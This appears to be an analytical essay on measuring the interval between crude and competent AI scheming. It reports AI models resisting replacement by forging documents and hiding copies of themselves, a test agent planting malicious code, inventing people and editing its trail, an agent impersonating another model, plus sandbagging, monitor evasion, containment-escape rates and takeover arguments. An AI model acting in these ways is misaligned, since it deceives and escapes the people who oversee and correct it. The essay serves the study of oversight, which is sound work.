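# Units for measuring the interval between crude and competent AI scheming

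## What is being measured and why the unit matters

In AI safety research, scheming means that an AI system knowingly and covertly pursues an aim its developers would reject. This definition closely follows *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, a Google DeepMind study by Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues of whether models have the skills that scheming requires. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) adds that the system must act strategically, with plans of several steps. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) requires only covertness and misalignment, and gives the example of coding agents that got round a guardrail against deleting files and destroyed important ones. All three definitions require concealment, so they exclude a model that openly refuses an instruction or gives a wrong answer out of ignorance.

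Researchers dispute how much AI scheming has happened so far. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) argues that many of the methods behind the evidence are too loose to support strong claims either way, and compares the field with earlier attempts to show that apes could learn language. The definition of scheming doesn't depend on settling when it first happened, or whether it has.

### Crude and competent scheming

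Crude scheming is scheming that ordinary oversight catches because the system plans badly, leaves traces or misjudges when it is being watched. Ordinary oversight is roughly what a company already applies to its human staff, such as code review and security monitoring.

Apollo Research's *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025) describes a good example of crude scheming. Apollo, which tests AI models for deception, put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 into a toy scenario where it could try to keep itself and its goal of animal welfare from being replaced. The model forged a binding legal commitment with fake signatures from regulators, drafted a press release, hid copies of itself in files with names like "emergency_ethical_override.bin", and wrote a script to restore all of this every few minutes, but it misconfigured the scheduled job. Apollo judged that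 the plan would probably have failed even in the toy setting, and a system administrator would very likely have noticed the file names.

Competent scheming is scheming that the oversight in use at the time would probably miss. The closest example is a hiring experiment by Phuong and colleagues, in which a model appeared to help people choose between two job candidates while following secret instructions to steer them towards the less qualified one. People who worked alone or with a neutral assistant chose correctly 97% of the time. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was the saboteur, people chose the wrong candidate without becoming suspicious in 43% of trials. Human researchers playing the same role succeeded in 32%, partly because they told outright lies and got caught, whereas the models tended to reframe the facts.

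The experimenters had told the model to do this, so the result shows skill, not inclination. Part of the advantage came from speed, since Gemini's rate of unnoticed sabotage fell by eight percentage points when the experimenters delayed its replies. In the same study, Gemini failed all 50 attempts at another task, which was to make a user miss a meeting and then remove the evidence. It worked out that it should delete the incriminating email, but it never cleaned the log. This failure matters more for dating the arrival of competence, because it shows that a model can be competent at one task while still crude at another. "Competent" therefore describes a system at a particular task under particular oversight.

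### Why the interval matters

The interval is the distance between the first crude scheming and the first competent scheming, in whatever unit one states it. People care about it because it is the period in which there is evidence to learn from and still time to act. Before it begins, researchers can only reason about scheming in advance or provoke it artificially. After it ends, a clean monitoring record loses most of its value, since a system that schemes well and a system that does not scheme leave much the same logs. (Some writers expect no interval at all, on the ground that a system good at deception would hold back until it could win.)

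An incident in July 2026 suggests how the interval can be useful. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, was running a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer still refused the code. AISI's security team noticed odd traffic leaving the system, and within about an hour the institute had stopped every run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs.

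AISI then began to build real-time monitoring of evaluations and finer controls on internet access, and started to search its past evaluations for similar behavior that nobody had noticed. The interval makes this kind of response possible, and AISI could respond because the attempt had failed visibly. But the attempt failed only narrowly, and by AISI's account this depended on human vigilance, not on a technical barrier that would stop a more capable agent.

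According to the same report, AISI had permitted open internet access because it judged the risk acceptable with earlier generations of models, and it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. Apollo had a milder version of this problem in 2025. Newer models had begun to check whether file sizes and dates in its scenarios were plausible, so Apollo had to keep repairing the scenarios. In both cases the safety work went out of date because the models had changed, regardless of how many months had passed. This is the first reason to be careful about the unit.

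### Four units

An estimate of the interval can use any of four units.

- Calendar time is the number of days, months or years between the two ends. Budgets, hiring and legislation all run on it, and anyone can check it.
- Public generations are publicly released models that each mark a clear step in capability over the one before, whatever their version numbers. Each gives outsiders a new system to examine. The count leaves out internal models, which a developer has trained and may already be using but has not released.
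- Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms and data, relative to a base year: if a new method reaches the same result with half the computation, effective compute doubles on the same hardware. The idea rests on work such as *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which separates the gains due to larger training runs from those due to better methods. The usual step is the order of magnitude (OOM), a factor of ten, so that three OOMs are a factor of 1,000.
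- AI research labor is research work on AI done by people and AI systems, counted in years of work by a human researcher of stated skill. It is an input to progress, and as Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, explains, it yields little unless there is also computing power to run the experiments. Data on the AI part of it may improve, since Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to track how much AI research AI itself performs.

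### Why "two years" is incomplete

Suppose two forecasters both expect the interval to last two years. The first expects one new public generation a year, with 500 researchers doing all the work without AI help. Her interval contains two generations and 1,000 researcher-years. The second expects a generation every four months, with AI systems adding as much research as another 1,500 people would. His interval contains six generations and 4,000 researcher-years, and presumably a much larger rise in capability. The numbers are invented, but these forecasters would disagree about almost everything that matters for preparing, despite agreeing on the interval's length in years. A testing team that needs six months to study each new model could keep up with yearly releases, but would fall behind by the second release if a new model came out every four months.

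Real periods of equal length have differed in this way. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines results on many benchmarks into a single capability score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two years before, with the pace changing in April 2024.

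Pretraining loss shows a sharper contrast. It measures how badly a base model (a model before the later training that makes it an assistant) predicts unseen text, so lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to figures that OpenAI had published for its own models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026. If the newer rate lasted two years, the loss would fall by 0.312, compared with 0.044 over two years at the older rate, which would need about fourteen years to produce the same drop. Loss is only one measure of capability. It doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that comes after pretraining and teaches models to solve problems and write code, as Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan points out in *Measuring model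 capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Even so, anyone whose sense of how much progress "two years" represents dates from before 2026 has good reason to reconsider it.

### Three questions inside one number

A single figure for the interval does not separate how far capability must rise between the first crude case of scheming and the first competent one, how fast it rises, and how much protective work can be done in the meantime.

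Distance and speed are easy to confuse because a change in either one moves the date. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates them when discussing a related question, how soon AI will fully automate AI research. He concludes from recent evidence that less distance remains than he had thought and that the field is covering it faster. For scheming, suppose a forecaster cuts her estimate of the interval from two years to one. If she now thinks the distance is half as long, she should expect fewer intermediate systems ever to exist, and so fewer clumsy failures to learn from, however hard people look. If she instead thinks progress has doubled in speed, she should expect all the intermediate systems still to appear, each staying at the frontier for half as long. A shorter distance naturally calls for more preparation in advance, while higher speed calls mainly for quicker testing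 and for people with the authority to act on the results before the next model replaces the one they tested.

Protective work, meaning the effort to understand, test, monitor and contain AI systems, proceeds at its own pace. The investigation that followed the July incident gives a sense of that pace. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the episode with altered information to see what would make the model stop, then ran eight recent models through 100 simulated scenarios they had built. They published the results on October 23, about twelve weeks after AISI discovered the incident. At the newer rate in OpenAI's data, loss falls as much in twelve weeks as it did in about twenty months at the older rate. An investigation of the same length therefore has much more progress to account for by the time it reports. One of the newer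 models, GPT-6 Astra, showed so much awareness of being in a simulation that the investigators left it out of the replay experiments.

Protective work does not necessarily lose ground as models improve, because AI can speed up some of it. When AISI reviewed the July runs, for example, it combined automated scanning of transcripts with manual reading by experts. But other parts depend on human participants, access agreements or decisions by senior people, and it is not obvious that better models make these faster. Neither the distance between crude and competent scheming nor the speed at which models cover it is therefore enough to determine how much protective work gets done.

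Kaplan reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, recently suggested that laboratories share a series of capability ceilings, defined by loss together with other measures. Each laboratory would promise to stay below the next ceiling until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to meet the standard set for that step. If laboratories kept to this rule, the length of the interval would depend on how quickly they did the protective work, so nobody would need to guess in advance how many months it would last.

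### The running example

The period from December 2024, when Apollo published its first suite of scheming tests, to the July 2026 incident at AISI can be measured in every unit. Using it as an example does not imply that competent scheming has arrived, since a volunteer maintainer saw through the attempt. Järviniemi and colleagues also found that Mythos 5 frequently described the people it was attacking as simulated, for reasons that did not hold up, so it is unclear how far the model was acting knowingly.

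## Fixing the two ends of the interval

Another estimator could move either date in the running example by many months without disputing any of the facts. The phrases "first crude scheming" and "first competent scheming" don't specify whether the behavior must be unprompted, how often it must happen, whether behavior in a test counts, which date to record, or whose models to include. Some of these choices move only one end of the interval, which changes its length as well as its position.

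### Prompted and unprompted behavior

An experimenter can tell a model to deceive, give it a goal that deception would serve, or give it an ordinary task. Apollo Research's tests of December 2024 mostly used the second method. Apollo instructed models to pursue a goal in six settings where scheming would help, and found that five of the models, including OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, schemed in at least one setting. In some runs they did so without any strong push towards the goal. An estimator who accepts this standard could start the interval earlier, because Scheurer and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4, playing a stock trader under pressure, acted on an insider tip and hid this from its managers.

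Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *SchemeArena*, measured how much prompting affects scheming. They gave five models from 2024 and 2025 400 scenarios, each built around an ordinary task that an honest agent could finish, and varied what else the instructions contained. With nothing added, the models schemed in 22–32% of runs. Pressure alone, such as a threat of replacement, raised the rates by two to eight percentage points. A long-term goal, such as staying deployed, raised them to between 74% and 81%. If an estimator requires scheming in half of all runs, these models meet that threshold only when given a long-term goal.

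The lowest figures, 22–32%, are the least reliable. The researchers kept a scenario only if at least one model had schemed in it during trial runs that included a goal and a hint, so these figures describe scenarios selected for producing scheming. The judge was also a model. Measured against human labels, it had 100% recall and 83% accuracy and precision, which is possible only if it labeled every run without scheming in the sample as scheming. Some of the scheming it found in the plainest condition may therefore be ordinary behavior.

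Other experiments fall between the categories. AISI found that neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 started to sabotage safety research on its own, but Mythos Preview continued sabotage already under way about twice as often as Opus 4.6 did. The estimator has to choose a convention for whether continuing sabotage counts as unprompted.

Prompting distorts an estimate most when prompted cases count at one end of the interval but not the other. This happens easily because nobody observes competent, unprompted scheming as it happens, so evidence about the competent end nearly always comes from experiments in which someone asked a model to evade oversight. In Google DeepMind's hiring experiment, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro followed instructions to sabotage. Suppose an estimator uses that result, from a model released in 2025, to date the competent end, but dates the crude end by the earliest unprompted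 cases in *Scheming in the wild*, which are from October 2025. The interval is then negative because the competent end is dated before the crude end.

### First cases, rates and real use

The date of a first case depends partly on how many times people run the model. If a model schemes once in 10,000 runs, a laboratory that does 100 runs has about a 1% chance of seeing it, while a million conversations should produce about 100 cases. The near end of the interval can therefore move earlier because more people use the model.

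Requiring a stated rate removes this effect, but the estimator must then say exactly which behavior the rate refers to. Anthropic reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or 21%. The attack on the software maintainer happened in one run, or about 2%. With a threshold of 10%, unsanctioned actions count as having arrived in July 2026, but attacks like that one do not.

The main evidence from ordinary use is *Scheming in the wild*, by three researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London. They collected 3.4 million posts from X that mentioned AI alongside words suggesting scheming or alarm and that included an image or a shared chat. One language model filtered these down to 183,420, and a stronger one scored the remainder out of nine. A score of five meant clear evidence, with a scheming-related explanation more plausible than a mundane one. After removing duplicates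 and experiments, the researchers had 698 incidents from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while posts that passed the filter rose only 1.7-fold.

This is good evidence that people were reporting many more credible cases, but weaker evidence that models had become more inclined to scheme. Nobody knows how many conversations the incidents were drawn from, and the researchers acknowledge that heavier use of agents, or more attention to good evidence, could explain some of the rise. The count also depends heavily on the scoring threshold, since 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly five and only 30 scored seven or more.

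The count also includes behavior that was only misaligned or only covert. In the highest-scoring incident, an agent published a blog post attacking a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library, who had rejected its code. The post was hostile but public, so it is not scheming in the sense used here. A closer fit is the agent that failed to start another model when its user asked, then pretended to be that model for seven hours.

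These incidents are in the collection because someone noticed them and posted about them. The method can therefore date crude scheming in real use, but not competent scheming. A fall in the count could mean that models had stopped scheming or that they had become better at it.

The July 2026 incident is hard to classify because it was a test that reached real people. It also ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. An estimator who counts any harm attempted against real people would include the incident, but one who counts only ordinary deployment would not.

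### Did the model know?

Scheming is by definition done knowingly, and the July incident shows how hard that criterion is to apply. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent reasoned at one point that GitHub, the site hosting the project, was probably real, yet apparently concluded that the developers were part of the exercise. In a statement included in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*, AISI said it could not yet be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

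The replays by Järviniemi and colleagues suggest two possible tests of a model's knowledge, what it says when asked and how it acts, and the two gave different results. The researchers stopped the episode just before the attack and edited the model's summary of its own work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider. With all 16 added, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in three of 25 runs.

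One test of whether a model knew something is whether it can state it when asked, and Mythos 5 passes that test. Another is whether the model reasoned about it while acting. The models in the study often fail this second test, because they explicitly considered real-world harm in only 11–57% of the runs in which they attacked. Asking directly is easier to standardize, but the second test is closer to what people ordinarily mean by a deliberate act. An estimator should choose one test before looking at the cases.

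### Dates and developers

A single case can have three dates: when the model became available, when it acted, and when somebody found out. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how far apart the last two can be. On July 30, 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic described three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, Anthropic checked some transcripts the search had missed and found another incident, from January. The test instructions had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, so these cases may not be scheming, but actual scheming could also go undiscovered for seven months.

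The date a model became available is best for measuring how fast models improve, because the other dates depend on when someone happened to run a test or read a log. The date of discovery matters more for planning a response. If the interval lasts two years and the first crude case goes unnoticed for seven months, only 17 months remain to act on it. Using discovery dates at both ends would make the interval look longer than it was, because competent scheming should take longer to find than crude scheming.

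The choice of developer can matter just as much. Suppose developer A's models first scheme crudely in January 2025 and competently in January 2027, while developer B's do so in June and September 2026. Across the field, the interval runs from January 2025 to September 2026, or 20 months. It is 24 months for A and only three for B, whose safety staff would be badly misled by the figure for the field. (They would at least have A's failures to study, if A published them.)

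Models from different developers respond differently to hints. In tests by Ruan and colleagues, o1 schemed in 71% of runs when given a light hint and 98% when given detailed hints about how to pursue a goal covertly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate rose only from 63% to 69%.

### How oversight moves the far end

Because competence is relative to oversight, the far end can move while the models stay the same. A laboratory that installs a better monitor may turn a competent schemer back into a crude one. Gaps in oversight have the opposite effect. Anthropic missed the January 2026 incident in its first search because it overlooked a set of transcripts, so the model needed no skill to go undetected.

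Oversight can also change how a model behaves. In SchemeArena, the three closed models schemed about five percentage points more often when their instructions told them that someone was monitoring their actions but not their reasoning.

AISI calls this side of the problem monitorability, which its *Technical primer* (2026) defines as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The monitor is usually another AI model. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that this model reviews an agent's actions and chain of thought, the text in which the agent reasons before acting.

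In May 2026, Jordan Taylor, a researcher at AISI, said as a personal view that people could usually catch AI systems that deliberately did bad things. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of that report, describes a test in which researchers asked models to break out of a simulated containment system. The monitor had access to the models' actions but not their reasoning. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped the weakest containment without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

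The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. If refusals count as failures, the share falls to about 16% (45% of the remaining 36%). The 45% is closer to a measure of skill, so it suits a prompted far end, while the 16% describes how often this model escaped unnoticed across the whole test. Neither figure reaches one half, and the monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated actions. A newer model that AISI identified only by a code name scored 32%, so the rate does not rise steadily from model to model.

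The chain of thought is also becoming less useful to monitors, because models can do more without written reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a similar result on a broader set of tasks, finding that Astra probably succeeds half the time, without written reasoning, on tasks that take people 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers, using data up to April 2026, had expected models to reach 30 minutes around the end of the decade. An estimate of the far end based on that forecast should therefore move several years closer, at least for schemes simple enough to plan without notes.

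This loss seems to follow from general progress. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) report that base models which predict text better also reason better without writing the steps down, and that reinforcement learning can make models better at controlling what they write. They expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as capability grows. If they are right, an estimate that assumes constant oversight will place the far end too late.

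If prompted scheming counts, AI has already reached the far end of the interval on at least one task. OpenAI reports that when its researchers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection. It could also sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors on certain sabotage tasks. These results do not show that it can scheme competently across all tasks. Google DeepMind designed a broader suite, with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, to rule out danger. A model that fails these tests is almost certainly unable to do severe harm by scheming, so it has not reached the far end, but a model that passes may not have reached it either.

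Unprompted tests are becoming less reassuring. Anthropic found that in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the model's awareness of being in a test shaped a substantive choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little indication of how much this changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. Without that information, good conduct in an audit is weak evidence that the far end of the interval is still some way off.

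A monitor can also miss harmful behavior that isn't scheming. Järviniemi and colleagues describe "motivated reasoning", in which a model reasons its way into believing that an attack is acceptable. A monitor reading that reasoning finds a justification for the attack rather than an admission of wrongdoing. The researchers note that, for this reason, Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in a separate incident. Anyone who counts every undetected harmful act as competent scheming will therefore date the competent end of the interval too early.

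One remedy is to record two dates for the far end of the interval. The first is when a model can usually beat a fixed set of monitors, such as those in use in January 2026, and it shows how far models have come. The second is when a model can usually beat the monitors in use at the time, and it shows when the danger arrives. If the gap between the two dates grows, protective work is gaining on the models.

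### Working definitions

The most measurable pair of definitions uses the same prompting and the same tasks at both ends.

- The near end is the date on which a model first became available that, given a goal its developers would reject, covertly pursues it in at least a stated share of runs, and that the stated oversight catches in most of its attempts.
- The far end is the date on which a model first became available that, with the same goals and tasks, escapes the stated oversight in more than half of its attempts.

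Anyone estimating the interval should say whether "available" means available to the public or inside the company. Removing the supplied goal from the definitions makes them cover unprompted scheming. This is closer to what people fear, but we will usually be able to date its competent end only in retrospect. The evidence so far fits some of these definitions better than others.

| Evidence | Date | Prompting | Setting | What it could mark |
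|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research's first suite | December 2024 | Goal given in most runs | Closed test | Near end, prompted |
| Ruan and colleagues | 2026, on models from 2024 and 2025 | With and without a goal | Closed test | Near end at a stated rate |
| *Scheming in the wild* | October 2025 to March 2026 | Ordinary use | Real use | Near end, unprompted |
| Google DeepMind's hiring experiment | Model from 2025 | Told to sabotage | Test on human participants | Nearly the far end, for one task |
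| AISI incident | July 2026 | Told to hack, but not to attack outsiders | Test that reached real people | Near end, unprompted, if the model acted knowingly |
| Taylor and colleagues | December 2026 | Told to escape | Simulation | Approach to the far end under weak containment |

The running example spans the first row to the fifth, where the first is a case of prompted scheming and the fifth is at most a case of unprompted scheming. It measures the time between staged tests and an incident with real targets, so the full interval from crude to competent scheming could be longer or shorter.

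### Could the interval be empty?

All of this assumes that crude scheming comes first. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, doubted this in an online exchange after the release of GPT-3. He defined a warning shot for a problem as a deployed model causing obvious real-world harm because of that problem, and said he expected no warning shots for deception by default.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, defended this by analogy with a ship's captain who fears a mutiny. The captain will probably see no failed attempts beforehand, because the plotters are clever enough to keep quiet until they are strong enough to win. Kokotajlo distinguished the ability to take over the world from the ability to deceive and the ability to judge whether a takeover would succeed. Even if all three improve gradually, the first attempt will come only when it is likely to work, as long as deception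 and judgement mature before the ability to take over.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that people deceive each other all the time and often get caught, so lesser deceptions by AI should show up first. He put 95% on deceptions that do minor damage, 90% on acts comparable to crimes, 60% on major harm that would be huge news, and 20% on a failed attempt to take over the world. These estimates assume that capabilities rise gradually and that nobody has solved the problem by the time AI systems able to cause the harm are doing a significant amount of work. He agreed it was plausible that a successful takeover would happen without a failed one first.

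The two therefore disagreed less than it first appeared, and much of their remaining disagreement was about the consequences of minor incidents. Kokotajlo thought these incidents would make institutions only moderately more careful, whereas Shah expected a major increase in caution.

The exchange shows that an estimator must also state how severe the scheming is at each end of the interval. If both ends refer to takeover attempts, the interval is probably empty, since Shah's figures give only a one-in-five chance of any failed attempt that could mark its start. If the near end can be a minor deception and the far end is a serious one, the interval almost certainly exists. But severity then increases along with skill, so a forecaster can't assume that lessons from agents faking their results will apply to agents planning something worse.

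Later events support Shah's view of the lesser harms. Malicious code and invented supporters, as in the July 2026 incident, would probably get a person prosecuted, though the doubt about what the model knew applies here too. The mutiny argument also depends on the schemer having a reason to wait. An agent that only wants to finish today's task has none, and a model that expects its developer to replace it in a few months has little unless it trusts its successor to share its aims. But the rise in test awareness suggests that models are getting better at judging their situation, as mutineers must, so the argument may apply better to future models than to the ones that have failed so far.

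In 2025, a forum writer called Strawberry Calm gave a different argument that the interval is empty. They argued that scheming does not persist once it is caught, because the developer halts deployment, trains the behavior away, or makes scheming less attractive by showing the models that it caught them. Scheming that persists must therefore begin at roughly the capability where it can succeed.

Strawberry Calm put the chance that scheming ever emerges naturally at 56%. If it does, the paper gives an 18% chance that it starts at the lowest of four capability levels above the models of 2025, 37% at the level of a professional researcher, 35% at that of the best human and 10% beyond that. The paper acknowledges that the underlying probabilities are intuitive, and their pattern is more useful than their values. At the lowest level, the chance of scheming is 2% for careful developers and 18%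 for the most careless, partly because even a weak model can get around poor safeguards. Scheming starts when a model's skill exceeds its developer's oversight, which happens with a less capable model if the developer is careless.

The removal argument changes which event marks the start of the interval. Crude cases still occur, so an interval that starts with the first one remains measurable. An interval that starts with the first scheming that persists would be close to zero, and after each correction the record would show no scheming until a competent case appeared.

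The weak point is the assumption that training removes scheming and not just its visible signs. In the AISI replays, Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, unlike Mythos 5 and several other Anthropic models. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it reasoned more about being in an alignment test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree over whether newer models behave better because training improved or because they are more aware of being tested. If training has worked, the near end can't be set until a new kind of failure appears. If awareness is the explanation, the models may have moved closer to the far end while their test results got better.

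## Counting in calendar time and in public model generations

Anyone can count months or public releases without access to a laboratory's records. Both counts depend on when the interval starts and ends, and each of those dates is known only as a range because testers examine only some models.

### Dating each end as a range

Suppose a testing group examines a model released in March 2025 and finds no scheming. The next model it examines, released in September 2025, schemes crudely. Developers released other models in between, so the first crude schemer could have appeared at any time in those six months. Suppose also that existing oversight catches most scheming attempts by a model released in June 2026 but misses most attempts by one released in December 2026.

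The shortest interval that fits these results is nine months, from September 2025 to June 2026, and the longest is 21 months, from March 2025 to December 2026. In general, if an interval starts between dates a₁ and a₂ and ends between b₁ and b₂, its length is between b₁ − a₂ and b₂ − a₁. The uncertainties add up, so two six-month gaps in testing produce a twelve-month range. If every date within each gap is equally likely and the start and end dates are independent, there is a 75% chance that the true length is between 12 and 18 months.

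The lower limit on the interval's length can be negative, in which case an estimator can't rule out that competent scheming came before crude scheming. For example, if the near end lies between March and December 2026 and the far end between September 2026 and March 2027, the length could be anything from minus three months to twelve months.

When n runs produce no scheming, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A hundred clean runs are consistent with a rate of up to about 3%, and a thousand with up to about 0.3%. Either bound is low enough if the estimator has set the near end of the interval at a rate of 10%, but neither can date a first case, because the next run might have produced one. If the model seems to have recognized the test, the estimator should go back to the last clean result without this problem and accept a wider range.

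### When the pace changes

People who disagree about AI can still agree on a deadline because they all use the same calendar. But an estimate in months depends on an assumed pace of progress, which people usually don't state.

The best-known measure of that pace is the time horizon, developed by METR, a research organization that tests what AI agents can do on their own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that a model completes with a given reliability, usually 50%. In AXRP's interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, one of the researchers behind the measure, gives examples. Picking out the file most likely to contain a password takes a person a few seconds. Writing a short script to process a data file takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes. Repairing a neural network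 after someone has scrambled its embeddings, the numbers it uses to represent its input, takes about eight hours.

METR fits a curve to each model's results. The chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is roughly 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵏ), where h is the time horizon and k describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The horizon measures task difficulty, and agents that succeed are typically several times faster than people.

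In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) recalculated the trend in January with more long tasks. The doubling time over the whole period was still 196 days, but it was 131 days (confidence interval 107 to 161) for models released since 2023 and 89 days for models released since 2024. Part of the difference comes from the choice of tasks, since the older suite gives 165 and 109 days for the same two periods.

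These figures also depend on when someone calculates them. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 up to that point. Five months later, using new tasks and several new models, METR estimated a doubling time for the two years together that was shorter than either.

The estimated interval depends heavily on the doubling time. If models need four more doublings to get from crude to competent scheming, the interval is about 26 months at 196 days per doubling, but just under 12 months at 89 days.

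Forecasts can go out of date within weeks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits her January 14 forecast. The longest measured horizon was then about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, and her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March, METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, so more than half of the doublings she had expected for the whole year had already happened. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, because its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

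That width reflects a shortage of hard tasks. METR now warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable on its current suite. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on internal data, provides a basis for a rough late-2026 figure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes it as finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to three times. If the time horizon's doubling time, previously 89 days, shortened in proportion, it would now be about 45 days, with a range of 30 to 68. This is an extrapolation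 from one developer's data, and nobody has measured it directly.

These figures may not carry over well to scheming. The doubling time is fairly robust. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how the analysis handles human completion times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves are less robust, because a systematic error in the human times as large as the normal spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An estimated change of pace is therefore more reliable than a claim that a model has reached a horizon of eight hours.

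A doubling may also represent different amounts of progress at different points on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. METR puts GPT-4 at under four minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at an hour, so models crossed this easier range between 2023 and early 2025. The scale itself may account for some of the rapid growth in time horizons since 2024.

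The most serious doubt about METR's trend is whether it holds for real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of the trend with data on how models perform on tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations imply. Critics have suggested that Anthropic may simply be further ahead than these two companies. But scheming against a real company's oversight probably resembles messy office work more than a self-contained benchmark task, so if Naam is right, an estimate that relies on METR's pace will date competent scheming too early.

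Calendar time is still usable. An estimator can write the assumed pace beside the number, as in "two years, at one doubling every 131 days", so that anyone can redo the calculation when the pace changes.

### What counts as a generation

Counting generations avoids the assumption about pace but needs a rule for what counts as a clear step in capability. The rule could require a new base model, a new training method, or a set gain on some measure of capability.

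A new base model is a natural place to start a new generation, because every model built on it shares the same pretraining, but developers often don't announce one. Outsiders look for clues such as a change in the tokenizer, the component that splits text into pieces for the model. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, reports a test in which seven OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to three versions of GPT-6, all split the same texts into the same number of pieces. A difference would have suggested a new base model, but matching counts are weak evidence against one, because a developer can train a new base model with an old tokenizer.

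A new training method can matter more for scheming than a new public model generation. When OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length before answering, the model became more capable and overseers gained a chain of thought to read. Counting new methods therefore identifies when oversight has to change. However, new methods are hard to count because they tend to arrive gradually and laboratories keep them secret.

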